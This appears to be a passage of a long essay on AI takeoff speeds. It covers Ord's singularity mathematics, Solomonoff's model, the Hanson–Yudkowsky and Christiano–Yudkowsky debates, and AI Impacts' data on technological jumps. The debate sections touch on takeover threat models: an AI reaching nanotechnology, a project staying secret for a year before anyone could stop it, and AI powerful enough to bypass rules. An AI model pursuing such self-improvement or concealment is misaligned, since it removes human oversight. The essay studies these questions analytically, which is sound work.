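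Ord describes one way A × log A could arise, where A is the number of AI researchers. If each researcher's productivity is proportional to log A, because they learn from each other's work, then total progress is proportional to A × log A. He concedes that the balance is delicate, since any tendency for ideas to get harder to find could push growth back below exponential, while slightly stronger feedback, such as A × (log A)², would produce a singularity.

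Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist best known for predicting "the singularity", preferred A × log A because it does not lead to infinite growth at a point in time. Ord recounts that Kurzweil thought the long-run data already showed the doubly exponential growth this formula produces, and found it hard to explain how "infinite knowledge" could come from a finite world. According to *singularity as phase transition* (2011), Kurzweil derived equations with hyperbolic growth in the appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, then dismissed them on the same grounds.

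Kurzweil allowed one possible exception. In the *Singularity is Near Epilogue*, he wrote that if a future civilization could create and colonize other universes, its intelligence could eventually exceed any finite level, which is "exactly what we can say" of mathematical singularities. But a quantity that rises by one unit a year also eventually exceeds any finite level. A finite-time singularity has to pass every finite level before a fixed date, and new universes wouldn't be enough for that unless they were also added faster and faster.

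Ord's condition makes a singularity hard to identify in advance, because whether the integral converges depends on f at every level up to infinity, which no finite amount of data can establish. Suppose some measure of AI ability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. If the pattern continued, ability would grow as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which has no singularity at any date. Someone who knew only the power-law formula would instead conclude from the same three months that p is above 1 and that ability will become infinite at a finite date.

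### What changes when improvement comes in steps

The equations so far treat improvement as smooth, so each gain in ability immediately speeds up the next. In practice, developers have to train, test and deploy a model before it can help build its successor. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time, and it determines whether a singularity is possible.

A system that starts with an ability of 1 and gains the square of its current ability in each generation reaches 2, then 6, 42, 1,806, more than 3 million and more than 10 trillion. If each generation takes a year, its ability never becomes infinite, because any finite number of years contains finitely many generations and each adds a finite amount. Under the continuous version of the same rule, dA/dt = A², ability becomes infinite after one year, when the system that improves in steps has only reached 2.

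The delay prevents ability from reaching infinity at a finite date, whether the system improves in steps or smoothly. Ord gets the same result from a smooth equation in which the current growth rate depends on the system's ability a fixed time ago. Such a system can still grow super-exponentially.

For a singularity, the generations themselves must get shorter. Ord proves that ability becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if two conditions both hold:

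- The generation times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total.
- The gains in ability add up without limit.

He calls the first the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve completing infinitely many tasks in a finite time. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on meet it, while 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on don't. The condition on the gains must also hold, but it is much easier to satisfy. A system gains without limit if it adds the same amount in every generation, or even slowly diminishing amounts such as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on.

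Two of Ord's examples show that growth without a singularity can be, for any practical purpose, far more explosive than growth with one. In the first, generation n takes 1/n years and multiplies ability A by 2^A. Starting from 1, ability rises to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a number with 620 digits, all within about two years, but it never reaches infinity in a finite time. In the second, generation n takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to ability. Ability reaches infinity after about a hundred years, but it has gained only about 70 units after half that time and about 460 with one year left.

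The theorem also separates generation time from doubling time, which people who track AI progress quote more often. Even if every generation takes a year, a system's doubling time can shrink towards zero because each generation brings a larger improvement than the last. That is enough for super-exponential growth, but only a shrinking generation time can produce a singularity. Ord therefore suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

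In smooth models, super-exponential growth without a singularity occurs only in a narrow band around A × log A. In Ord's stepwise model it is the normal case, because it requires only that gains grow faster than ability and that generations have some minimum length.

### Solomonoff's machines with a speed limit

In Chalmers's version of Ray Solomonoff's speed explosion, the doublings take two years, one year, half a year and so on, so they end at year 4. This meets both of Ord's conditions. According to Ord, the roboticist Hans Moravec later found that speed doesn't have to double each time. If the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, the generation times are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, which add up to about 1.6 times the length of the first. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the total time is infinite and there is no singularity.

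The original model was more realistic than the simple series because it included money. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) assumes that the cost of computing halves every four years when human computer scientists do the work, and that the halving speeds up in proportion to the size of the research community. Buyers spend a fixed sum each year on AI researchers, which join that community. As computers get cheaper, the same sum buys more AI researchers, which make computers cheaper still. Once AI researchers make up most of the community, it grows at a rate proportional to the square of its size, so p is again 2.

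Solomonoff calculated how long this would take at different levels of spending. If a year's budget could buy machines equal to the whole human community at the starting prices, growth would become infinite after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget it would take about eleven years, and with a hundredth about twenty-one and a half. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long because computers keep getting cheaper.

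He didn't take the infinity literally, and he thought the doubtful part of his equations was the assumption that costs would keep falling exponentially. So far, that decline had required a series of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. Although "infinity is a bit high", he still thought it very likely that the research community could grow at least a hundredfold within the eleven years.

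Now suppose that each doubling in the simple series takes at least a month, perhaps because somebody has to make and install the new chips.

| Doublings completed | Speed (start = 1) | Month reached without a floor | Month reached with a one-month floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 24 | 24 |
| 3 | 8 | 42 | 42 |
| 5 | 32 | 46.5 | 46.5 |
| 6 | 64 | 47.25 | 47.5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 47.95 | 51.5 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 47.99995 | 61.5 |
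| 30 | about 1 billion | just under 48 | 71.5 |
| No end | infinite | 48 | never |

The two versions are identical for the first five doublings. The sixth would have taken three weeks without the floor but now takes a month, as does every later doubling, so growth becomes exponential, with speed increasing about 4,000-fold every year. The floor delays the thousandfold gain by only three and a half months.

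A higher floor makes much more difference. If no doubling can take less than a year, the thousandfold gain takes eleven years instead of four. Any physical process takes some time, so there must be a floor, which rules out a literal singularity. How long a takeoff would last depends on the floor's height, which the mathematics can't determine.

Ord expects the floor to differ greatly between parts of AI development. Designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips, takes decades. Improving how a company trains its models takes months. An AI agent can rewrite its scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools and instructions, in seconds. But the fastest loops cover only a small part of what makes an AI system capable, and Ord thinks their gains would soon run out if nothing else improved. An agent that keeps rewriting its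 scaffold may find some useful changes, but the model inside it stays the same.

Progress could also come from shortening the slow loops. Ord discusses a proposal by the researchers Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson in which AI systems find ways to train their successors faster, so each generation arrives sooner. If this could continue indefinitely, it might produce a singularity. Eth and Davidson don't claim that it could, and Ord expects training time to reach some minimum that research can't reduce.

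### The phases of an explosion

Combining these limits, Ord sketches an intelligence explosion whose growth curve changes shape. At first human researchers do all the work, and ability grows exponentially at roughly the pace people can manage. As AI systems take over more of the research, the time each generation takes falls from what humans need towards what machines need. The growth rate rises throughout this period, so the curve is super-exponential, and someone who fitted a hyperbola to it might predict a singularity.

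Then generation times approach their minimum. If each generation still improves ability by the same percentage, growth becomes exponential again, but with a much shorter doubling time than before. If each generation adds only a fixed amount, growth becomes linear. Finally, ability approaches a ceiling set by physics, a shortage of data or the limits of the AI's basic design, and the curve flattens into the top of an S.

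Ability could also near its ceiling before generation times reach their floor, in which case there might never be a clear exponential phase at machine speed. Ord's sequence is a plausible sketch rather than a forecast, and he puts no dates on it.

An intelligence explosion could still be very large even though infinite growth is impossible. In Ord's sketch, ability could rise by many orders of magnitude between the time AI takes over most of the research and the time the curve flattens. Ord also thinks that even a tenfold speedup could be dangerous, without any super-exponential growth.

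### Infinity on one scale, 100% on another

Even a perfectly measured singularity might mean less than it seems to, because the infinity can come from the choice of scale. Suppose that an AI system fails at 10% of its tasks, and that its failure rate falls by one percentage point each month. Its success rate rises in a straight line from 90% to 100% over ten months. But the average number of tasks it attempts per failure starts at 10 and reaches 20 after five months, 100 after nine, 1,000 after 9.9, and infinity after ten. This second curve is a hyperbola with p = 2, even though the failure rate fell at a constant pace.

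Ord calls such cases "coordinate singularities", a term from physics. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained an infinity at the event horizon, the boundary from which nothing escapes. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity disappears in a better system of coordinates, while the one at the centre does not. The infinity in tasks per failure likewise disappears when one switches to percentages.

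Other changes of scale leave a singularity intact. Chess players' Elo ratings are logarithmic, so a program whose rating rises linearly is improving exponentially when measured by its odds of beating a fixed opponent. Both descriptions are correct, and neither is obviously more natural. But if the odds became infinite at some date, so would the rating, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit. Taking logarithms also can't create a singularity, though it can turn super-exponential growth into something slower.

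This affects some of the most widely quoted measures of AI progress. METR, which evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of the software tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. Ord argues that this "time horizon" behaves somewhat like the average time between failures. An infinite time horizon would show that a system was perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test, however long they were. The system might still be poor at learning on the job or coming up with original ideas, and another system might solve much harder problems with far less computing power. An infinite time horizon also wouldn't by itself make the next generation arrive sooner, since it measures how long a system can keep going rather than how fast it works.

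The efficiency of AI software, which is the quantity in the economists' models, is more closely related to the speed of research. But it too could become infinite while some abilities remained limited. Much recent progress has come from training models on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. Ord suggests that where no such check exists, performance might level off even with unlimited computing power. If so, infinite software efficiency on a certain date would mean that a machine could solve every checkable problem by then, but it might be no better than a person at the rest.

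## Why do critics expect a continuous takeoff?

A takeoff could last only a week even if infinite growth is impossible, but Bostrom's critics have other reasons to doubt one that fast. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks improvements come from too many places for one project to outgrow the world. Katja Grace and the reading group she ran on *Superintelligence* thought developers would use up the easy gains before a machine reached human level. Paul Christiano expects a slightly worse version of any world-changing AI to come first and also change the world. Most of the replies come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has defended a sudden takeoff more forcefully than Bostrom has.

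### Could one project outgrow the world?

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in a long series of blog posts in late 2008, collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is their word for a rapid, local burst of self-improvement. According to the definition quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, Yudkowsky expected it to take weeks or hours and to produce something far smarter than anything else around.

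Hanson objected mainly to the claim that the takeoff would be local. He found it plausible that machines would eventually do nearly all mental work better than people, and that the world economy would then grow much faster. He didn't believe that a single machine, built with a tiny fraction of the world's resources, could go from weaker than one person to stronger than everyone within weeks. His argument is about how widely the gains would spread, and is compatible with rapid change in the world as a whole.

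Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that each help to improve the others. It plans to improve them in private, round after round, until it can dominate most industries. Hanson accepted that such loops of improvement exist and contribute to growth, but he argued that they usually run out quickly. He counted no more than three in all of history that had substantially changed the world's growth rate.

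The closest real case Hanson knew was the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that a team could use computers to build tools for building better tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart foresaw the future of computing unusually clearly, but the tools didn't make his team radically productive, even at improving its tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because good tools also need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users.

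When Hanson read *Superintelligence* in 2014, he made the same objection to its growth curve. Bostrom had drawn humanity's abilities as a flat line for the machine to cross. Hanson argued that everyone else would be improving their software too, and that most of the feedback that helped the project would also help them. If a project starts with a thousandth of the world's research capacity, it must double its capacity relative to the rest of the world about ten times to catch up. If it doubles every six months and the rest of the world stands still, that takes five years. If the rest of the world doubles every seven months, it takes thirty-five years.

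Hanson also thought that a mind needs thousands of good modules, and that improving them all would take far more innovation than building nuclear weapons and rockets did. In nine years as an AI researcher, he had never seen the choice of overall design make a huge difference. He compared Bostrom's picture to that of someone in the year 1000 who has heard that industry is coming and imagines a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in the town square. AI Impacts reports a more general version of his view, that academic progress (measured by citations) and innovation don't usually come in large lumps. Hanson made an exception for brain emulation. An emulation that almost works is of little use, so success could bring a sudden gain.

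Yudkowsky replied that intelligence depends mostly on architecture, which in turn depends mostly on deep insights. He defined an insight as knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did. Hanson agreed that such insights exist but expected a few large ones among a great many small ones.

Yudkowsky's best evidence was human evolution. By his figures, people and chimpanzees share 95% of their genetic material and separated only a few million years ago, yet chimpanzees have almost no technology. He suggested that one improvement in our ancestors' brains had led to the next, perhaps from modelling other minds to language to politics, in a cascade that never started in chimpanzees. If undirected natural selection could produce such a cascade, AI developers might come upon one too.

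Hanson answered that chimpanzees fell behind because useful genes can't cross from one species to another. People, by contrast, copy each other's inventions, which has limited how far the first inventor gets ahead. Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody could copy a better AI architecture into a human brain. Hanson then asked why other AI systems couldn't copy it. This seems to be the better question, because Yudkowsky had explained why people might fall behind AI, but not why one AI would leave all the others behind. In 2026 Bostrom estimated that the leading company was only a few months ahead, which fits Hanson's account of competitors copying ideas better than it fits the chimpanzee comparison.

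The two men also disagreed about how much growth a takeover would require. Hanson put it at more than twenty orders of magnitude, or about sixty doublings, and understood Yudkowsky to mean that this could happen in roughly a week, with a doubling every three hours. Yudkowsky said he meant some years of work to reach a critical point, then a gain of two to six orders of magnitude before the AI could develop molecular nanotechnology, and more after that. He added that a foom lasting two years would support his argument just as well. Hanson replied that the world might then have a year to notice the AI and destroy it. Yudkowsky thought a project could stay secret that long.

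Hanson also distrusted the equations. In a real economy, dozens of factors speed each other up, usually producing exponential growth with rare jumps to a faster rate. Anyone who models only two of these factors and leaves out everything that slows them down can get a curve that accelerates to infinity. Bostrom's equation in Box 4 has only one variable, so it is open to the same objection.

Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky foresaw how AI would develop. Hanson wrote in 2014 that software might rival human abilities "in centuries", as programmers slowly added to their libraries of modules. Language models have since acquired a wide range of skills through a single training process, which is much closer to Yudkowsky's idea of a general method. But Yudkowsky had expected a well-designed mind to need so little data that a small group of programmers could teach it at first. The models that succeeded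 needed enormous amounts of text and computing power.

### Would any easy gains be left at human level?

The member of Grace's reading group who predicted that AI would read most of the internet before it reached human level applied the same reasoning to Bostrom's other overhangs. If more computers help and are cheap, a project will have bought them by the time its AI reaches human level. It will also have made any other gains that don't require human-level intelligence. One participant added that a program for finding better algorithms doesn't need to understand the outside world, so narrow tools might make many of the software improvements before a general AI exists.

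An overhang could survive if a machine couldn't use it below some threshold, like the one in Bostrom's example of an AI with two subsystems. If a machine can't read at all until its general reasoning reaches a certain level, the libraries will still be unused when it gets there.

As someone in the group noticed, this explains one discontinuity by assuming another, that the ability to read would arrive all at once. That would need an explanation, and it didn't happen in language models, which benefited from more text when they could barely finish a paragraph and continued to benefit as they improved.

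Another participant made the better reply that a machine whose thinking matched people's in quality would immediately be superhuman, because it would also have a computer's speed and memory. This is probably true, but such a machine would have beaten people at many tasks well before then, using its speed and memory to make up for weaker thinking. Matching people in quality might therefore not stand out much from what came before.

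A human-level machine might also earn or steal money for more hardware. That would matter a great deal to Bostrom's nine hackers in a basement, but much less to a government or company already spending all it could.

The group's other complaint was that the book gives no quantities. Bostrom expected effort to grow, but effort on ordinary projects grows all the time without a takeoff. For one project to overtake the world, either the growth in effort or the position of the crossover has to be unusual, and Bostrom didn't estimate either.

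The crossover does not by itself determine how long competitors would have to respond. Suppose a company employs 1,000 AI researchers and its competitors employ 99,000. At the crossover, the company's system does as much work as its 1,000 researchers, which raises the company's share of the world's effort from 1% to about 2%. To match the competitors, the system would have to do the work of 98,000 people, even if no competitor had a similar system. That would take between six and seven more doublings. At Bostrom's fastest speeds, these would take almost no time, but at one doubling a year, everyone else would have more than six years to respond.

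### A slightly worse machine comes first

By 2018 Christiano had taken over from Hanson as the main defender of the gradual view, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Christiano's essay *Takeoff speeds* argues that a worse version of a technology is easier to build and so usually comes earlier, and that a slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would have nearly as large an effect on the world. If both claims are true, the world will already have changed enormously by the time the extremely powerful AI arrives.

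Christiano also put the argument in terms of money. If a company can raise enough to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier half that sum would probably have paid for an AI that could transform the world but not take it over. Somebody would have built that earlier AI, because its owner would have had six months of enormous profits. He thinks the same reasoning applies to self-improvement, because an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it.

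Christiano turned this into a prediction people can check. By his test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. He also expected an eight-year doubling before the first two-year one. The next table shows annual growth on three invented paths to a one-year doubling.

| Year | Gradual | Compressed | Abrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
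| 2 | 8% | 4% | 4% |
| 3 | 15% | 4% | 4% |
| 4 | 25% | 4% | 4% |
| 5 | 40% | 10% | 4% |
| 6 | 65% | 35% | 4% |
| 7 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Total growth, years 3 to 6 | 3.3-fold | 1.6-fold | 1.2-fold |

Only the gradual path meets Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, which requires world output to double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. The compressed path has intermediate stages, but output grows only 1.6-fold in the four years before its first one-year doubling, so Christiano would count it as a fast takeoff.

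Failing the test would be unusual, but there may be precedents. AI Impacts looked for past periods in which world output doubled without first completing a doubling over a span four times as long. It found two apparent cases, one of them between 4000 and 3000 BC, though estimates of output that far back are very rough.

Christiano later made the argument more precise in a discussion with Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress. He suggested asking of any AI how long it would take to foom. He expected that time to fall smoothly and guessed that it might halve every year. Going from two years to two hours takes about thirteen halvings, so at that rate an AI that could foom in two years would arrive about thirteen years before one that could do it in two hours.

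On this guess, the slower system also finishes first. A system that starts today and needs two years finishes two years from now. One built a year from now needs one year, so it finishes at the same time, and one built two years from now needs six months, so it finishes six months later. If developers start each system as soon as they can, the first foom to finish lasts between one and two years, and it ends before anyone can build a system that fooms in two hours.

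The takeoff these critics expect is still very fast. In the most extreme version Christiano found plausible, AI output doubles every year while people do the research, then in six months once AI takes over, then in three, and so on. The intervals after AI takes over add up to a year. He thought it more likely that people and AI would work faster together than AI alone, making the change more gradual. He still put the chance of a sudden takeoff at about a third.

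### Nuclear piles and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky went through the essay section by section in September 2021 and then argued with Christiano directly. Their exchange was bad-tempered in places, but the transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021) contains the most serious replies to the continuous view. Yudkowsky accepted that a slightly worse machine would come first but denied that its effect would be only slightly smaller.

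His favourite example was the first nuclear reactor, a pile of graphite and uranium that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. Each splitting atom releases neutrons that split, on average, k further atoms. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows until something stops it if k is above 1. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky had described how Fermi's team added a fifty-seventh layer and withdrew the last control rod, bringing k to 1.0006. The radiation then doubled every two minutes. In an almost identical pile with k at 0.9994, the reaction would have died away.

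For self-improvement, k would be the size of the further improvements that each improvement makes possible. Yudkowsky's example of a weak loop was an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, applied to itself. If it gets 20% more done after the first round, it gets 24% more done after the second and 24.8% after the third, and never exceeds 25%, which corresponds to a k of 0.2. The table shows the results of an initial improvement of size 1 for other values of k.

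| k | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | Improvements add up to 1.25 |
| 0.5 | Improvements add up to 2 |
| 0.9 | Improvements add up to 10 |
| 0.9994 | Improvements add up to about 1,670 |
| 1.0006 | No limit; each round's gain doubles every 1,155 rounds |
| 1.1 | No limit; each round's gain doubles about every 7 rounds |
| 2 | No limit; each round's gain doubles every round |

The table shows a real threshold at k = 1, so the step from a mediocre self-improver to a good one can matter far more than the difference in their designs would suggest. But the table also supports Christiano's argument, because below the threshold the loop still multiplies whatever people contribute. At k = 0.9, every improvement that human researchers make is eventually worth ten, so AI progress would become much faster before it could continue without them.

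If each AI improvement leads to an average of k further improvements, growth is slow when k is just above 1. The reaction in Fermi's nuclear pile, with a k of 1.0006, doubled in two minutes because each round took about a tenth of a second. If a round of AI improvement took a month, the same k would give a doubling time of 96 years. A sudden takeoff needs either very short rounds or a k that jumps from well below 1 to well above it.

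Yudkowsky did expect something like a sudden leap. Cotra described the disagreement using Christiano's curve, which relates an AI's ability to the time it would need to foom. That time is infinite for a weak AI, which can't foom at all, and becomes finite at some level of ability. Yudkowsky expected the first finite value to be small. Christiano expected it to be large and then shrink over several years, and he agreed that this was probably their main disagreement.

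Christiano and Yudkowsky drew different lessons from human evolution. Christiano argued that chimpanzees are nearly useless at science because natural selection never favored scientific ability. In his view, human scientific ability was a side effect, and side effects can change abruptly even when the trait under selection changes smoothly. AI companies try to make their systems useful at every stage, so he argued that usefulness should improve more evenly. Yudkowsky answered that, whatever traits were under selection, a fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like brain produced one that could make spaceships as well as hand axes. He concluded that such changes exist and that an AI project could come across one.

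Much then depends on what that change was. Christiano thought it was mainly a larger brain, or more of the improvements already under way in other primates. Yudkowsky asked why elephants, whose brains weigh three to four times as much as ours, had not become intelligent long ago, and concluded that human ancestors must have had better algorithms. Christiano and Cotra replied that elephants have fewer synapses and that birds do a great deal with tiny brains. Cotra also pointed out that a difference between dinosaurs and people is no evidence of a major innovation between chimpanzees and people. When she asked whether anyone had calculated how quickly brains should have grown on the simpler theory, Yudkowsky had no calculation to offer. Evolution shows that a large change in ability is possible, but it is little evidence of how likely one is when thousands of engineers are looking for smaller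 changes first.

### Choosing the trend line

Yudkowsky's second complaint was that people who like smooth graphs can nearly always find one afterwards. His main example was the board game Go. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo surprised many in the field by beating a professional player in 2015 and one of the world's best in 2016. By 2021, Christiano was describing this as not far from the trend.

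Christiano measured the progress of Go programs in "stones", where one stone is a fixed difference in rating between players. The programs had improved by about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015. Yudkowsky suspected that someone had searched for a unit that made the jump disappear, and said the obvious measure was Elo, the standard rating system. Christiano answered that his stones were a multiple of Elo points, and that the graph he used dated from 2014, before AlphaGo existed.

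This shows that Christiano did not choose the measure in hindsight, but his own figures show a considerable jump. Programs had been gaining roughly 200 Elo points a year, and AlphaGo's successors reached a rating about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken sixteen years, but it took about five. After allowing for faster hardware and flaws in the ratings, Christiano gave as his best guess that DeepMind had been about ten years ahead of schedule.

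Christiano attributed AlphaGo's jump to how little had been invested in Go before. Very few people had worked on Go programs until a large laboratory took up the problem, so easy gains remained. But a technology that matters to the economy attracts investment, and by the time it is important, large teams have already tried the obvious improvements. Christiano called this the difference between an innovation and an industry. He expected AI research to have received trillions of dollars in investment by the time it could transform the world, which would leave little room for another jump like AlphaGo's.

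Yudkowsky replied that investors often narrowly miss the approach that works. The Wright brothers were not at the centre of the transport industry, and the first atomic bomb was not a small improvement on the explosives armies were already buying. Somebody might similarly spend a billion dollars on the crucial method before anyone else had spent a hundred million on it, even if trillions were going into other kinds of AI. Christiano's argument depends on there being no such overlooked method. He could reply that methods this important are rarely overlooked, which could be checked against the historical record of jumps. But a large total investment in AI doesn't show that companies have explored every promising approach.

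### Is world output the right thing to measure?

Yudkowsky expected the world economy to keep growing at about its usual rate until AI killed everyone, perhaps in seconds. He thought there would be no warning in economic output because regulation and habit prevent AI from affecting it. Researchers can design a vaccine in a day, and most of the remaining delay before people receive it comes from getting permission, so an AI that designed one in an hour would hardly get it to them sooner. He thought the same was true of houses, which are often illegal to build, and of cars that can drive themselves in 99% of situations. Only an AI powerful enough to bypass the rules would have a large effect, and by then it would be too late to matter.

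Christiano and Cotra thought Yudkowsky was looking at the wrong industries. They expected explosive growth to begin not with houses and hospitals but with chips, data centres, robots, solar panels, mining and shipping, where firms mostly sell to other firms and face fewer rules. Yudkowsky conceded part of this. If computer manufacturing quadrupled from 2.5% of world output, total output would rise by less than 10%, but he said that would start to look like part of a foom.

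His concession suggests a better measure than total output, which Christiano's test uses. The growth that matters most for self-improvement could happen in a small part of the economy and barely affect the total. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore a good reason to watch computing and AI research directly. It is a weaker reason to think that nothing will happen before the end, since AI companies don't need a regulator's permission to use AI in their own research.

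### What would change their minds?

Hanson's view would be in doubt if one project pulled steadily ahead of the rest even though everyone could see roughly what it was doing, or if the leader could exploit a single insight that others couldn't copy. A rapid takeoff shared among many companies would not count against his view, since he has always allowed for one. The important evidence against the objections from Grace's group would be a large stock of hardware, data or algorithms that AI systems could suddenly use on reaching human level, but not before.

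In the 2021 exchange, Christiano named several things that would count against his view. He said his prediction would have been wrong if AI had transformed the solar system by 2025. He would move towards Yudkowsky's view if total spending on AI research rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion within a year, because a sudden rush of money leaves easy gains for whoever arrives first. He would also be surprised by AI products that went straight from worthless to hugely valuable. He predicted that income from Codex, OpenAI's new programming assistant, would start low, perhaps under $10 million a year, and then double every year. He thought a hard takeoff could still follow if people refused to use AI for AI research and then changed their minds when it was already very capable.

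Yudkowsky said that if AI clearly caused world output to grow by 10% in a year, he would agree that events favored Christiano's view, although his own model allowed for it. His model came closer to ruling out trillions of dollars of investment and revenue before the decisive system, and the investment, at least, has since moved a long way in that direction. He suggested that his own view would gain support if systems like GPT-3 stopped improving with size and needed a new architecture, because the human brain would then look more like a special invention and less like a scaled-up chimpanzee brain. He could offer few other predictions that would come true before the end of the world. Christiano complained that such a theory shouldn't get credit for predicting AlphaGo or anything else.

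Christiano's own test has a similar weakness, because nobody can settle it until output first doubles within a year. It does become more demanding as time passes. If that doubling came in 2030, the takeoff would count as slow only if output had already doubled over a four-year period, at the latest from the start of 2026 to the end of 2029. If output grows in 2026 at the 3 to 4% that Christiano gave as normal, it would have to grow by an average of about 25% in each of the next three years to double in time.

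## Have technology and AI advanced in jumps or in small steps?

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued from a few favourite cases, such as the nuclear pile and AlphaGo, but anyone who looks for a jump or a smooth curve can usually find one. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, is more systematic. It covers 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the power of explosives. Most progress came in small steps, but about a third of the trends contained at least one very large jump.

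### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts measured a jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it came. Suppose some quantity stood at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by 2 units a year, and now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken a hundred years at the earlier rate but took only five, so the jump is 95 years. The researchers recorded every jump of more than ten years and called those of at least a hundred years "large". A new point can lie far above a line drawn through a few scattered points without being much of a surprise, so they also judged whether each jump clearly broke with an established trend, and called it "robust" if it did.

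They found 88 jumps of more than ten years' progress, 39 of them large. Only 14 were both large and robust, and these came from ten events. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes each event, and the table shows five of them.

| Event | Quantity | Size of the jump |
|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 years |
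| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | about 400 years |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 years |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy released per weight of explosive | about 7,000 years |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature at which any material superconducts | 140 years |

Explosives took about a thousand years to go from half the strength of TNT to twice its strength, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. But AI Impacts found no clear improvement in the damage an army could do per dollar. The telegraph was also a jump only by some measures. It took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

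Jumps were much more common in single features of a product, such as the size of a ship, than in other trends. The 16 product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, and the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. If AI is similar, sudden gains on a single test should be fairly common and sudden gains in overall usefulness much rarer.

Whether an advance looks like a jump depends on the growth curve one expects. The ship Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any before it. It lost money for years, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for about four decades. Measured against an exponential trend, it was about 400 years early. But the Royal Navy's largest ships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, which would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s, and against that curve the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years early. Someone who expected exponential growth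 would likewise see jumps in an AI takeoff that followed a smooth hyperbola.

### How often should one expect a jump?

The 38 trends are not a fair sample of technology, because AI Impacts was looking for jumps. It asked for examples on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty for them and searched Google Images for abrupt graphs. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers collected around ninety suggestions this way and chose among them without a formal procedure, partly based on where they could find data. Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had a large, robust jump, and AI Impacts treats that percentage as a loose upper bound for technology in general. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately found that 12 of 50 technologies had a "big" jump. Its author guesses that a third of those 12, or 8% of the 50 technologies, would pass a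 test as strict as AI Impacts'.

Large, robust jumps occurred about once per thousand years in any given trend, which implies about a 1% chance of one in a particular measure of AI in a particular decade. But a rate per year may not apply to a takeoff. If AI made a century of ordinary progress in five years, the chance of a jump would be 0.5% if jumps depend on elapsed time, and about 10% if they depend on the amount of progress. The study can't determine which is right. Large, robust jumps accounted for 14% of the progress in an average trend, so most of the progress came in other ways, even in a collection of trends chosen for their jumps.

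Only two of the trends concerned AI. Chess programs' ratings rose so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that Grace found a point four years ahead of trend eye-catching. AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012 and set off the boom in deep learning, was a few years ahead of a very short trend. Go was not in the collection, but Christiano estimated that AlphaGo came about ten years early, which is about the smallest lead that AI Impacts counted as a jump.

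Jumps also tended to come with a lasting change of pace. Fifteen of the 38 trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in fourteen of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 ceramic and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking, but if it holds, a jump is a reason to expect more fast progress soon.

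### How long AI took to cross the human range

Yudkowsky argued that the village idiot and Einstein are almost at the same point on the scale of intelligence. If so, AI should pass from one to the other quickly. AI Impacts tested this on single skills by comparing the dates when programs matched a beginner with the dates when they matched or passed the best people.

| Task | Start | End | Time taken |
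|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the best human rating, 2006 | about 49 years |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Best human player, 2017 | more than 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner, 1998 | Strong professional, 2018 | about 20 years |
| ImageNet | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 years |

Chess has the best data. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the first complete chess program at a rating of about 800, the level of a beginner, though that figure comes from a diagram with no stated source. By 2006 the best program had reached 2,902, a little above the highest rating any person has held, after an average gain of 43 points a year. Over the next fourteen years the best rating rose to 3,558, an average gain of 47 points a year. Programs therefore improved at about the same average pace within the human range and beyond it.

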